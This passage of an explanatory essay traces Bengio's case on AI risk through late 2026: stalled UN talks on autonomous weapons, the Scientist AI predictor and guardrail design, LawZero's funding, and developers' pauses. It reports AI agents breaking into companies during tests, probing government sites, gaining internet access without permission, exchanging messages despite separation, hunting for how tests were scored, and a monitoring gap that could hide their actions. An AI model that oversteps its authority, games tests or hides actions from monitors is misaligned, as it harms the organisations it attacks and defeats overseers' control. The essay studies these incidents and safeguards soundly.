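One company's refusal doesn't stop the weapons from being built if another company will supply the model. In the two-company game, Bengio wanted governments to penalise whoever built dangerous agents, but here a government penalised the company that refused, which gives its competitors a reason to accept the terms it rejected.

### The UN talks

Civilian AI law does little about this. Hinton has pointed out that the European rules exempt military uses, according to R&D World. The main attempt to bind armed forces everywhere has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. Its existing protocols restrict mines and incendiary weapons and ban lasers designed to blind people permanently.

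Hopes for an agreement on autonomous weapons were fairly high in the autumn of 2026. On 4 September a group of government experts reached consensus on a report outlining elements of a possible agreement, but left open whether it would be legally binding. Human Rights Watch and two other organisations wanted states to spend the next year negotiating a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting negotiations, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set the end of 2026 as the deadline for this.

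The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended on the morning of the 21st after overnight talks. The member states agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. More than 100 states had favoured a treaty, but decisions require consensus, so a single state can block them. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) relays reports that Russia dragged out the negotiations and that the United States opposed binding rules.

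Ukraine was among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one, even though few countries have gained more from putting autonomy on drones. These positions are compatible because a protocol could distinguish between kinds of autonomy, banning machines that hunt people without supervision while permitting terminal guidance toward a target that a pilot has chosen.

States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, without Russia or the United States, as they did with anti-personnel mines in 1997. Most of the world joined that treaty, but Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left because they feared a Russian attack. A ban that a dangerous neighbour has not signed may therefore fail when its members feel they need the weapon most.

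The deadlock in Geneva is discouraging for Bengio's hope of a treaty on rogue AI, but a country that owns autonomous drones has much less to gain from banning them than from preventing rogue AI. The drones mainly endanger the people they are sent to kill, whereas a rogue AI would endanger every country, including the one that built it. Even Russia and the United States would therefore have a reason to agree to a treaty, provided their leaders believed the danger was real.

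## 2025 and 2026: Bengio's attempt to build a useful AI without goals

Bengio expects people to build agents whatever the danger, but he is trying to build an AI that is not an agent. One reason is that if people could get many of AI's benefits without agents, countries would give up less by restricting agents and would find it easier to sign a treaty on rogue AI. The other is that if people build agents anyway, a system with no goals of its own could check what the agents propose to do.

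In the earlier game with two companies, a company gave up 5 by holding back when its rival also held back, so only an expected penalty above 5 would deter it from selling agents. Suppose a non-agentic product added 2 to the earnings of any company that held back. Holding back would then cost only 3, so an expected penalty just above 3 would be enough. But this assumes that a company selling agents could not also sell the non-agentic product. If it could, it would earn the extra 2 either way, and the expected penalty would have to be above 5 again.

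Bengio and colleagues propose a system called *Scientist AI*, which would explain observations and estimate probabilities but would not act to reach goals. They also want to use it to find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent. An untrusted agent would be a poor assistant for that research because it might suggest code with a hidden back door.

### How it would answer questions

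The 2025 design has two parts. A *world model* generates theories of cause and effect that could explain the data. An *inference machine* then answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions, giving more weight to better theories.

A theory's weight depends on how well it predicts the data and how short it is. Each extra bit needed to write it down halves its starting weight, so a theory ten bits longer than its rival starts out 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times less likely. If the data are 100 times more probable under the longer theory, the longer theory ends up only about ten times less likely.

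Nobody could list every possible theory, so the inference machine would be a neural network that learns to approximate the average. It could train on cases simulated by the world model, much as AlphaGo learned from games against itself. Bengio and colleagues expect its answers to approach the correct average as developers add computing power. They concede that researchers have tried these methods only on narrow subjects, with much smaller networks than the leading AI models use.

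Such a system could do a good deal of science. Given two theories of a disease, it could look for the experiment that would best distinguish them, and human researchers would decide whether to run it. It would be less help to the shop owner who wants higher sales. It could estimate the chance that a price cut would raise them, but the owner would still have to change the prices.

### Keeping goals out

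Bengio and colleagues think today's models can pick up goals by imitating people, who have goals, and through reinforcement learning, which rewards the models for getting results. Scientist AI's training is meant to avoid both.

The developers would separate facts from claims in the training data to prevent imitation. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Flat Earth Society page which states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. An ordinary language model learns to produce sentences like that one. Scientist AI would learn only that the society made the claim, and would treat the claim as a hypothesis, presumably a very unlikely one. If someone in the data begs not to die, the system should try to explain why the person wrote this rather than learn to beg.

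To avoid rewarding results, the developers would train Scientist AI on a fixed set of data and never adjust it based on the effects of its answers. A forecaster rewarded whenever its published forecasts came true might learn to predict that a bank would fail, because the prediction would start a run on the bank. Scientist AI would not be rewarded for causing such an outcome. It would also keep no memory from one question to the next, which would make it harder for it to carry out a plan. Users could also ask it what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer.

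The 2026 paper turns this idea into a mathematical condition called *consequence-invariance* and tests it on a simple example. A number moves up or down by one at each step. If the forecaster gives "up" a probability between 25% and 75%, that becomes the true probability. A forecaster with the goal of getting the number to 10 could therefore favour "up" when the number is below 10 and "down" when it is above.

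The condition requires the forecaster to treat up and down as mirror images. If it pushes the number up from −5, it must push it down from 5. That moves the number away from 10, so the forecaster cannot steer toward 10 from every starting point. But it could steer toward 0 from both sides without breaking the condition, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. They require only the training process to meet the condition, because a partly trained system will make lopsided errors.

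### Could it develop goals anyway?

A network might still end up with a dangerous goal by accident, even if nothing in its training rewarded one. The main theorem of the 2026 paper limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

probability ≤ C × R

To define R, Bengio and colleagues group possible predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. The proof is short, but it is harder to tell whether R and C are small.

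Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To seriously harm 100 healthy users, the chatbot might have to send each of them 100 dangerous replies, and the predictor would have to approve all 10,000. If one predictor in 100 made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000.

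They add that the theorem does not assume that mistakes are independent, and that independence is a poor assumption because a single flaw can cause many mistakes. A predictor that underrated the harm of slowly growing dependence on a chatbot might approve all 10,000 replies without having any goal. The calculation is a good reason not to worry about scattered errors, but it gives little reassurance about errors that share a cause.

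As for C, nothing in the training signal points toward dangerous predictors, so training could favour them only by coincidence. This is plausible, but Bengio and colleagues admit that nobody can directly calculate C or R in practice. They suggest training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

Even a predictor with no hidden goals could approve something terrible. The theorem measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the same data, so it gives no protection against hazards that the data do not reveal. The system's explanations might also omit beliefs that it cannot put into words. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the proposal as an "architectural" bet that developers can direct growing capability into explanation instead of open-ended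 agency. The theorem makes it much clearer what that bet depends on, but someone still has to build the system to find out whether it works.

### Checking an agent's actions

*AI Safety* (2026) describes the newer version of the design, which puts all the agency in an outside program. This program receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions. The predictor estimates the consequences of each action, and fixed rules then allow the action, require a human's approval or block it.

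One example in *AI Safety* is an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Suppose the patch is for a hospital's network, and the predictor considers three theories about it. All the numbers here are illustrative:

| Theory | Weight | Chance of serious harm if the theory is true | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch works as intended | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| The patch conflicts with older devices | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
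| An attacker has tampered with the patch | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| **Average over all three** | | | **about 0.006** |

If the hospital's limit is 0.001, the check blocks the patch. A system that used only the most likely theory would have estimated the risk at 0.0001 and installed the patch. More than four-fifths of the estimated risk comes from the tampering theory, to which the predictor assigns a probability of only 1%. Bengio and colleagues want this caution because ordinary training can leave a network relying on a single explanation when others fit the data equally well.

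The hospital can also use the figures to decide what to investigate. If its staff ruled out tampering, the average would fall to 0.001, which is right at the limit. If they then tried the patch on the older devices and found no conflict, the average would fall to 0.0001, and the patch could go ahead.

But if the estimates are right, the check would block about 994 patches that would have caused no serious harm out of every 1,000 like this one. Leaving the network unpatched may also be dangerous, so the 2026 version compares the risk of going ahead with the risk of holding back. If an unpatched network had a 2% chance of causing serious harm, the check would no longer block the patch. Bengio and colleagues warn, however, that choosing the right limit needs separate analysis when holding back is itself risky.

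Because the comparison uses the odds of harm, the check can block an action that adds little danger and allow one that adds far more. If it blocked anything that at least doubled the odds, it would block an action that raised the risk from 0.01% to 0.1%, but allow one that raised it from 10% to 15%. A designer would probably want an absolute limit as well. Small increases can also accumulate. If each of 50 approved actions raised the odds by 10%, together they would raise them 117-fold. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest a risk budget for the whole series of actions, but leave the details to future work.

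A clever agent might also fool the check. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues mathematically that such a filter cannot reliably block every harmful request to a more powerful AI. The 2025 proposal already required the checker to be at least as capable as the agent. According to the paper, it is then unclear why anyone would use the untrusted agent, since the trusted system could do as much for a similar cost. Bengio and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection, suggesting that people who want a powerful agent could start by turning Scientist AI itself into one, with its checks in place.

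### Turning it into an agent without the checks

Someone else could do the same and leave out the checks. Bengio warned in 2023 that a wrapper could turn a safe oracle into an agent, and he and his colleagues accept that this applies to Scientist AI. A user could also misuse Scientist AI without a wrapper by asking it how to make a biological weapon.

Their technical reply is to have a second copy of Scientist AI judge whether a question or its answer is too dangerous. This would work while the developer controlled the system. But someone who stole the model could run it without the second copy, and it would be more useful to them the better it understood the world.

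Bengio and colleagues stress that technical measures alone cannot solve this problem, and call for security around the system, legislation and treaties. The 2026 theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents that people build on top of the predictor. So Scientist AI would need the same limits on access that Bengio proposed in 2023 for other superhuman systems, and those limits would have the same weaknesses.

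### Would companies use it?

Gwern's economic argument seems to count heavily against a system that only answers questions, since customers have mostly paid for finished work. Bengio and colleagues argue that their system could learn from less real-world data than today's models, which might make it cheaper to train. They don't claim it would outsell agents in a free market. They seem to rely mainly on the political argument that governments might agree to restrict the dangerous alternative if people could get many of the benefits safely.

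The check has better commercial prospects than the oracle. Anthropic's auto mode suggests that customers will accept an automatic check when it saves them from approving every action. A hospital might pay for one that caught a tampered patch. But a checker at least as capable as the agent could roughly double the cost of computing and would block a lot of harmless work. Few companies would accept these drawbacks to prevent damage to other people.

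The check is also voluntary. A company that used it could weaken it just by raising the limit from 0.001 to 0.01, which would let the hospital's patch through. People who want to cause harm would remove the check. Bengio and colleagues therefore need the binding rules of premise 5 whether or not Scientist AI works.

If it did work, though, the rules would be easier to write. Bengio's first proposed ban made an exception for agents proved safe, but in 2023 no developer could have proved that a powerful agent was. With a reliable predictor, developers could apply for that exception, and regulators could inspect the estimates, the limit and a record of what the check had blocked.

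### What LawZero has produced

Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the organisation began inside Mila and chose to be a non-profit to protect itself from market and government pressure. It has no shareholders who might want it to sell agents, so it avoids one of the forces that Bengio argues push developers to build them.

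Scientist AI still needs a lot of computing power. On 27 July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating its core components. On 16 September Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million in funding for LawZero. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* puts Canada's share at C$150 million and Germany's at €100 million. According to the September announcement by LawZero (2026), the money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and a dedicated computing system in Canada, which LawZero will set up with the companies Hypertec and 5C.

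This is a lot of money for a research non-profit, but less than half a percent of what Anthropic raised when it went public in November. Governments that depend on LawZero's success are betting that a project much smaller than Anthropic can build something good enough to change what they are willing to restrict.

LawZero's published results are much more modest than its plans. The 2026 paper defines an honest predictor and proves the theorem about dangerous ones, under assumptions that Bengio and colleagues defend with informal arguments. The whole design depends on separating facts from claims in the training data, but the paper only lists requirements for this and gives no finished method. In September, LawZero was still saying that Scientist AI "is expected to" provide guardrails for today's leading models, speed up science and improve understanding of AI's risks.

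The guardrail may be the easiest of these to test soon. Under the 2025 plan, the researchers would build an early version by adapting an existing language model before they trained a full Scientist AI from scratch. LawZero could try this version on the dangerous commands from Anthropic's experiment and compare it with the classifier behind auto mode. LawZero would also have to count the harmless commands it blocked, because a guardrail that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command.

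## July to December 2026: unauthorised actions by agents and pauses by developers

In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI attacked a real company, at a time when LawZero had no finished guardrail. Bengio argues that people will build dangerous agents even if they know of the danger. Before the attack, a sceptic could reply that the danger was only theoretical. The following months are a better test of Bengio's claim because developers knew what their agents had done and could decide whether to stop.

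### What the agents did

On 21 July OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion about a week earlier, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could hack, but nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, yet they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them.

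Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But he fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better aligned than this one, could hijack enough computers to take over the entire internet. This is a guess about capabilities that nobody had yet demonstrated.

Other developers reported similar incidents. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three unnamed organisations. On 5 August Meta reported that its Muse model had hacked another company. On 18 September Google said, in response to questions from the *Wall Street Journal*, that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. All of these intrusions happened during tests.

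Developers run agents so often that even rare misbehaviour happens regularly. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs, or one organisation for every 47,000 runs. At that rate, a million runs would lead to break-ins at about 21 organisations.

Some agents also took unauthorised actions outside these tests. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that searched federal websites over the summer. Some obtained keys to Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. Others collected free information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more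 than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

It is not always clear whose agents were responsible. The research laboratory Transluce found that agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website in a way that resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but it did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI. The penalties Bengio proposed in 2023 would be hard to apply in such cases, because a regulator cannot fine a developer for an attack that nobody can trace to it.

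Nobody appears to have given any of these agents a destructive goal like ChaosGPT's. Under the formula in Bengio's FAQ, the incidents are small examples of C, in which an agent is dangerously misaligned although its user intends no catastrophe. They provide no new evidence about B.

### Bengio's explanation

Meta blamed its incident on a "misconfiguration" in a test run by an outside firm. A faulty test can explain how an agent reached a real company, but not why it attacked one. On 11 September Bengio suggested in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that the reason lies in how developers train their models.

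As in the 2025 paper, Bengio traces the agents' goals to imitation and reinforcement learning. The texts that a model imitates are full of people trying to survive and control their circumstances. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for reaching correct answers, completing tasks with software tools or other people, and behaving in ways that human raters approve of. The rewards stop when training ends, but the model continues to act as if it could still earn them. Bengio therefore proposes to predict what an agent will do by asking what a rational goal-seeker would do in its place.

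A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this could produce cheating. Suppose an agent passes a test 40% of the time by honest work and 90% of the time by finding out how the test is marked. If the developers catch a fraction q of the cheating and give it no reward, cheating still earns more on average when

0.9 × (1 − q) > 0.4

which is true whenever q is below about 56%. Developers who catch half of the cheating would therefore still be training the agent to cheat. Communication can pay in the same way. Several agents with overlapping goals can do better by sharing what they learn, even if nobody told them to cooperate.

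This fits METR's finding that the agents at Hugging Face were looking for the scoring method. But Bengio offers his account as a set of hypotheses, and one incident supports them only modestly. A developer could test them by giving copies of one model different amounts of reinforcement learning and counting how often each copy exceeded its instructions. Bengio also has a stake in the answer, since LawZero is building a system meant to avoid both kinds of training. If he is right, fixing the test environments will not be enough to stop the misbehaviour, which will become more severe as models improve.

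He adds that this outcome is "not inevitable" and that effective governance and a different way of training could correct it. This is consistent with his claim that people will build dangerous agents anyway. He expects the behaviour to result from companies' current training methods, and he expects competition to keep those methods in use unless rules or a better method change that.

### What stopped and what continued

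OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work after July.

| Made public | Company | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, though its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Work toward releasing GPT-6 Astra |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability, and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Other training and product releases |
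| 25 September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models and their use inside the company | 11 days, until 1 October | Releases of cheaper models |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | A successor came out 50 days later | Sales of GPT-6 Astra |
| 30 November | Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks, until January | Smaller-scale research and sales of existing models |

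The first pause was a response to the Hugging Face attack, as the title of ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) indicates. Six days after restarting its largest training run, OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its own safety rules. OpenAI started with a limited group of organisations, and the version it released to the public refuses advanced hacking requests. The company evidently took the danger seriously, but it responded by adding safeguards and selling the model.

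The September pause went further, halting internal use of OpenAI's most capable models as well as their training. It began after a research model gained limited access to the internet without permission. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and said it expected to have to pause again. Before restarting, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, then repaired the weaknesses they found. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that agents had no route to the internet that was both trivial to exploit and hidden from its monitors. This is some reassurance, but it does not rule out a route that was harder to exploit.

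Outsiders could not follow the pause as it happened. OpenAI announced it on about its fifth day, and reported only on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October. A rival that wanted to pause for as long as OpenAI did could not have known when to resume. On 22 October, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, had published weaknesses from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

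Customers would hardly have noticed the pause. In the middle of it, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* presented two cheaper models that the company had trained with methods similar to Astra's. A week later, with training still paused, OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol, which it advertised as having "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of Astra's price. On the same day it introduced agents that can take on "ongoing responsibilities", according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Such responsibilities seem closer to open-ended goals than to bounded tasks.

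GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of OpenAI giving something up. The company had planned to release the model in October but shelved it because it did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority in internal tests. Researchers inside the company had raised concerns. The model was a finished flagship that would have earned money, and no law required OpenAI to hold it back.

OpenAI soon filled the gap in its range, releasing GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The company claims that the model is better than GPT-6 Astra on several tests and has made important progress at finding and exploiting security flaws. *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026) describes additional filters that block some security-related requests. Such filters protect against users who ask for help with an attack, but GPT-6.1 Astra could exceed its authority without any such request. OpenAI may have corrected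 that problem too, though the filters are not evidence that it did.

OpenAI had strong competition that month. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic on 9 November, Google between 10 and 18 November, and OpenAI on 17 November. All three had reported break-ins by their agents since July and were selling more capable models by the end of the year.

### A delay without an incident

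Anthropic's delay of 30 November is different because, according to Amodei, no particular incident prompted it. He said the company wanted to improve its security and the alignment of its models. The delay affects *pretraining*, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow, and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the company had recently suspended the release of new frontier models to the general public.

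ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports Amodei saying that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, stopping completely for the six-week pause would use up about half of it. But smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei acknowledges that this will make up for part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

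Before the delay, Anthropic was also improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to a November estimate by METR, which the company had invited to examine its internal data. Even if Anthropic did no work for six weeks of a year and kept up this pace for the other 46, it would make nearly 1.8 times (2 × 46/52) as much progress as in a full year at the old pace.

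Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research meant to make the next one more capable, though safety and security research may go ahead. Amodei aims to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI builds its successor without human involvement, and that successor builds the next.

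He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the 14 days his own company has adopted. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, so a 14-day wait would take up less than a fifth of the time between those releases, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would take up most or all of it. The comparison is rough, because the waiting period would begin when training ends, which is usually before the release. But it suggests why a company might adopt the shorter wait on its own and ask for the longer one only if its rivals must also comply. UNN attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors.

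Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic's safety policy used to contain a firmer commitment to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company dropped this pledge in February and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

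The new policy makes restraint depend on what rivals are doing, much as in the game with two companies. It also removes the pledge when a competitor is close behind, which is when a company is most tempted to skip a pause and the pledge would have been most useful. Anthropic did better than its policy in November, when it delayed training even though, by Amodei's account, the leading companies are close together. But it could decide not to wait next time, and outsiders now have no promise to hold it to.

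### Requests to slow down together

The people asking for restraint in 2026 mostly wanted governments to help everyone slow down at once. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July, was more cautious. It said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

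This request does not require anyone to slow down, so a company could support the letter and still train its next model immediately. The request implies that acting alone would achieve little and that joint action is not yet possible. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a more definite meaning for pacing, which is controlling when developers in a given country, or everywhere, may build AI above a specified level of capability. It suggests that it may be good to start with domestic rules rather than wait for an international agreement.

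Amodei's September essay proposes three steps, of which a company can take only the first alone. That step is for every frontier company to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, much as some banks have regulators working on their premises. Anthropic committed to this immediately. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei warns that some of these agreements are legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals. The third is coordination with authoritarian states, where compliance would be hard to verify.

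In this scheme, a company accepts monitoring even if it acts alone, but slows down only together with the others. Putting monitoring first makes sense because, in the two-company game, restraint could last without a regulator only if each company could promptly see what the other was doing. Embedded evaluators might make that possible.

Amodei also says he did not support a pause in 2023 because models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study during the extra time. He compares studying those models to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about alignment research, but it doesn't answer Bengio's reason for acting early. Bengio wanted laws and treaties in place before dangerous agents existed, and governments could have spent those three years working on them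 even if researchers had learned nothing from the models.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the September essay and accepted that a shift toward safety would have drawbacks, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, also backed the essay. On 30 November, hours after Anthropic announced its delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they want laboratories to agree on these limits and put safeguards in place before each step up. They also think it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", as quoted in Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026). Landymore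 sarcastically implies that Altman could act on his own concern.

Despite the joke, Altman may sincerely want a slower race and still expect to lose if OpenAI slows down alone, like any player in a prisoner's dilemma. But this excuses a company only for skipping steps that would be useless or ruinous unless its competitors took them too. Telling the public on 1 October that it had resumed training, for example, would not have weakened OpenAI's competitive position.

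Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied on 15 September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had already delayed a model on its own (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). On this view, developers don't need a common rule if each one stops when it finds a problem. The weakness is that each company judges its own model, and the most optimistic company releases first. President Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that the United States was leading China and was not going to be "putting on brakes".

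### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics of the proposed slowdown suspect the large companies of regulatory capture, or wanting safety rules that are too expensive for smaller rivals to follow. Bengio disagrees because a slowdown by the leading companies "would cost them money", Infobae reports (in Spanish).

Bengio's reply is incomplete, because a rule can cost a company money and still leave it better off than it would be without it. Suppose a leading company earns 100, a slowdown would reduce this to 90, and a new competitor would reduce it to 80. The company does better with the slowdown if the same rules keep the competitor out. Amodei writes that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Bengio's reply is therefore more convincing about a company that slows down alone than about one that asks for everyone to slow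 down.

Amodei's proposals do not look much like regulatory capture, though. His law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so smaller ones would be exempt until they came close. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that he also wants American states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for damage caused by their negligence even if they have obeyed the AI rules. A company that mainly wanted protection would more likely ask for one lenient national rule and immunity for anyone who followed it. The charge of capture is still somewhat plausible in the case of a company trying to join the leaders, as it was under Bengio's licences.

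Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, so investors were at least not alarmed. But the essay announcing the delay also described how the company was using Claude to replace software it had bought from others, and Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell. Investors may have bought Anthropic's shares because of the software replacement and ignored the delay, so the rise does not settle how much restraint costs.

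### Resistance or a short interruption?

The pauses refute a crude version of Bengio's argument, that competition prevents any developer from ever stopping. OpenAI halted work on its best models while rivals were close behind, and shelved a flagship. Anthropic postponed a training run that it could have started. These decisions support Grace's complaint that people who worry about AI treat any pressure to build as unlimited.

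However, premise 4 is only that knowledge of the danger will not stop *all* developers, and in 2026 it did not permanently stop any of the leading ones. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and the company released seven GPT-6 models between 3 September and 17 November. Each pause began after an agent had done something it should not have, and neither took an existing agent off the market.

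Earlier in the summer, US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks, and US officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Fortune criticises these interventions for their lack of rules and transparency. But developers could not cut them short as easily as a voluntary pause, which supports Bengio's view that restraint needs the force of law.

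It is also doubtful that OpenAI was resisting its incentives. A developer whose agents break into other companies can expect lawsuits and investigations, and agents that escape its controls may damage its own systems. Condon describes growing pressure from legislators and experts. Once the harm was public, a short pause may have been in OpenAI's commercial interest. If so, the same interest may lead developers to pause after other accidents that people notice and can trace to them. It would give them much less reason to pause over harms that stay hidden or fall on people who cannot complain, and pausing afterwards would not help if the first serious accident were a catastrophe.

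Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of resistance, because the company accepted a disadvantage before an accident forced it to. But the delay came after four months of incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic, and three weeks after the company had released a new flagship. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the larger strategy. Amodei believes that Anthropic can start a "race to the top" by showing that careful practices attract staff and customers, so that other companies copy them. He concedes that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Thezvi answers that Anthropic induces others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward safety, which is a bad trade if the safety practices they copy are inadequate.

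Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if its safety work has not progressed enough by January. An extension would be much stronger evidence of Anthropic's willingness to delay than the first six weeks, particularly if OpenAI and Google were training new models during it, because Anthropic would then be falling behind and might not catch up.

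## What governments had adopted by December 2026

Anthropic can extend or end its delay without asking any government. Throughout 2025 and 2026, Bengio kept asking governments to take such decisions away from companies. In 2023 he had proposed banning powerful autonomous agents, but most of his later proposals depend on how capable a system is.

### Bengio's demands of 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 Bengio signed an appeal for international "red lines" that AI developers must not cross. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* reports that the more than 200 signatories wanted these limits in force by the end of 2026, with strong enforcement. The appeal did not say what the limits should be. In 2024 many of the same people had signed a more specific statement, which proposed banning AI systems from copying themselves autonomously, seeking power, launching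 cyberattacks on their own or hiding their abilities in tests. Such rules would restrict what agents do without banning their development.

A month later Bengio signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this will be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, released the statement on 22 October. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, gives its terms and names Bengio among the first signatories. Stuart Russell, who also signed, said it was not a ban in the usual sense, because it only asks for adequate safety measures. Russell's description fits the first condition well, but the second would allow the public to refuse a superintelligence even if every scientist thought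 it was safe.

Unlike Bengio's GPT-4 threshold of 2023, the prohibition would not affect Luna's shop in San Francisco. But it would cover a superintelligent system that only answered questions, so LawZero could not develop Scientist AI to that level until both conditions were met.

Speaking about agents in Singapore in May 2026, Bengio asked for digital trails, clear accountability and agreement between countries on how to measure AI risks, according to The Straits Times. He also asked why AI companies did not have to pass safety tests before deployment, as the makers of drugs, aircraft and elevators do. A digital trail would help the owner of a database find out which agent wiped it and who had given that agent access, but it would do less to prevent the damage.

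The summer's break-ins made Bengio's requests more urgent. In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, published by TIME on 9 September, Bengio (2026) called the break-ins "a real-world preview of what it looks like to lose control of AI". The following week he compared AI to nuclear weapons and said that institutions, treaties and democratic safeguards must govern it, according to The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*.

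His fullest list came on 23 September. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he asked for the following:

- No company or country should develop an AI system that could cause large-scale harm.
- Developers must show independent experts that a system is safe to train and safe to deploy.
- Frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, should need a licence, as medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants do.
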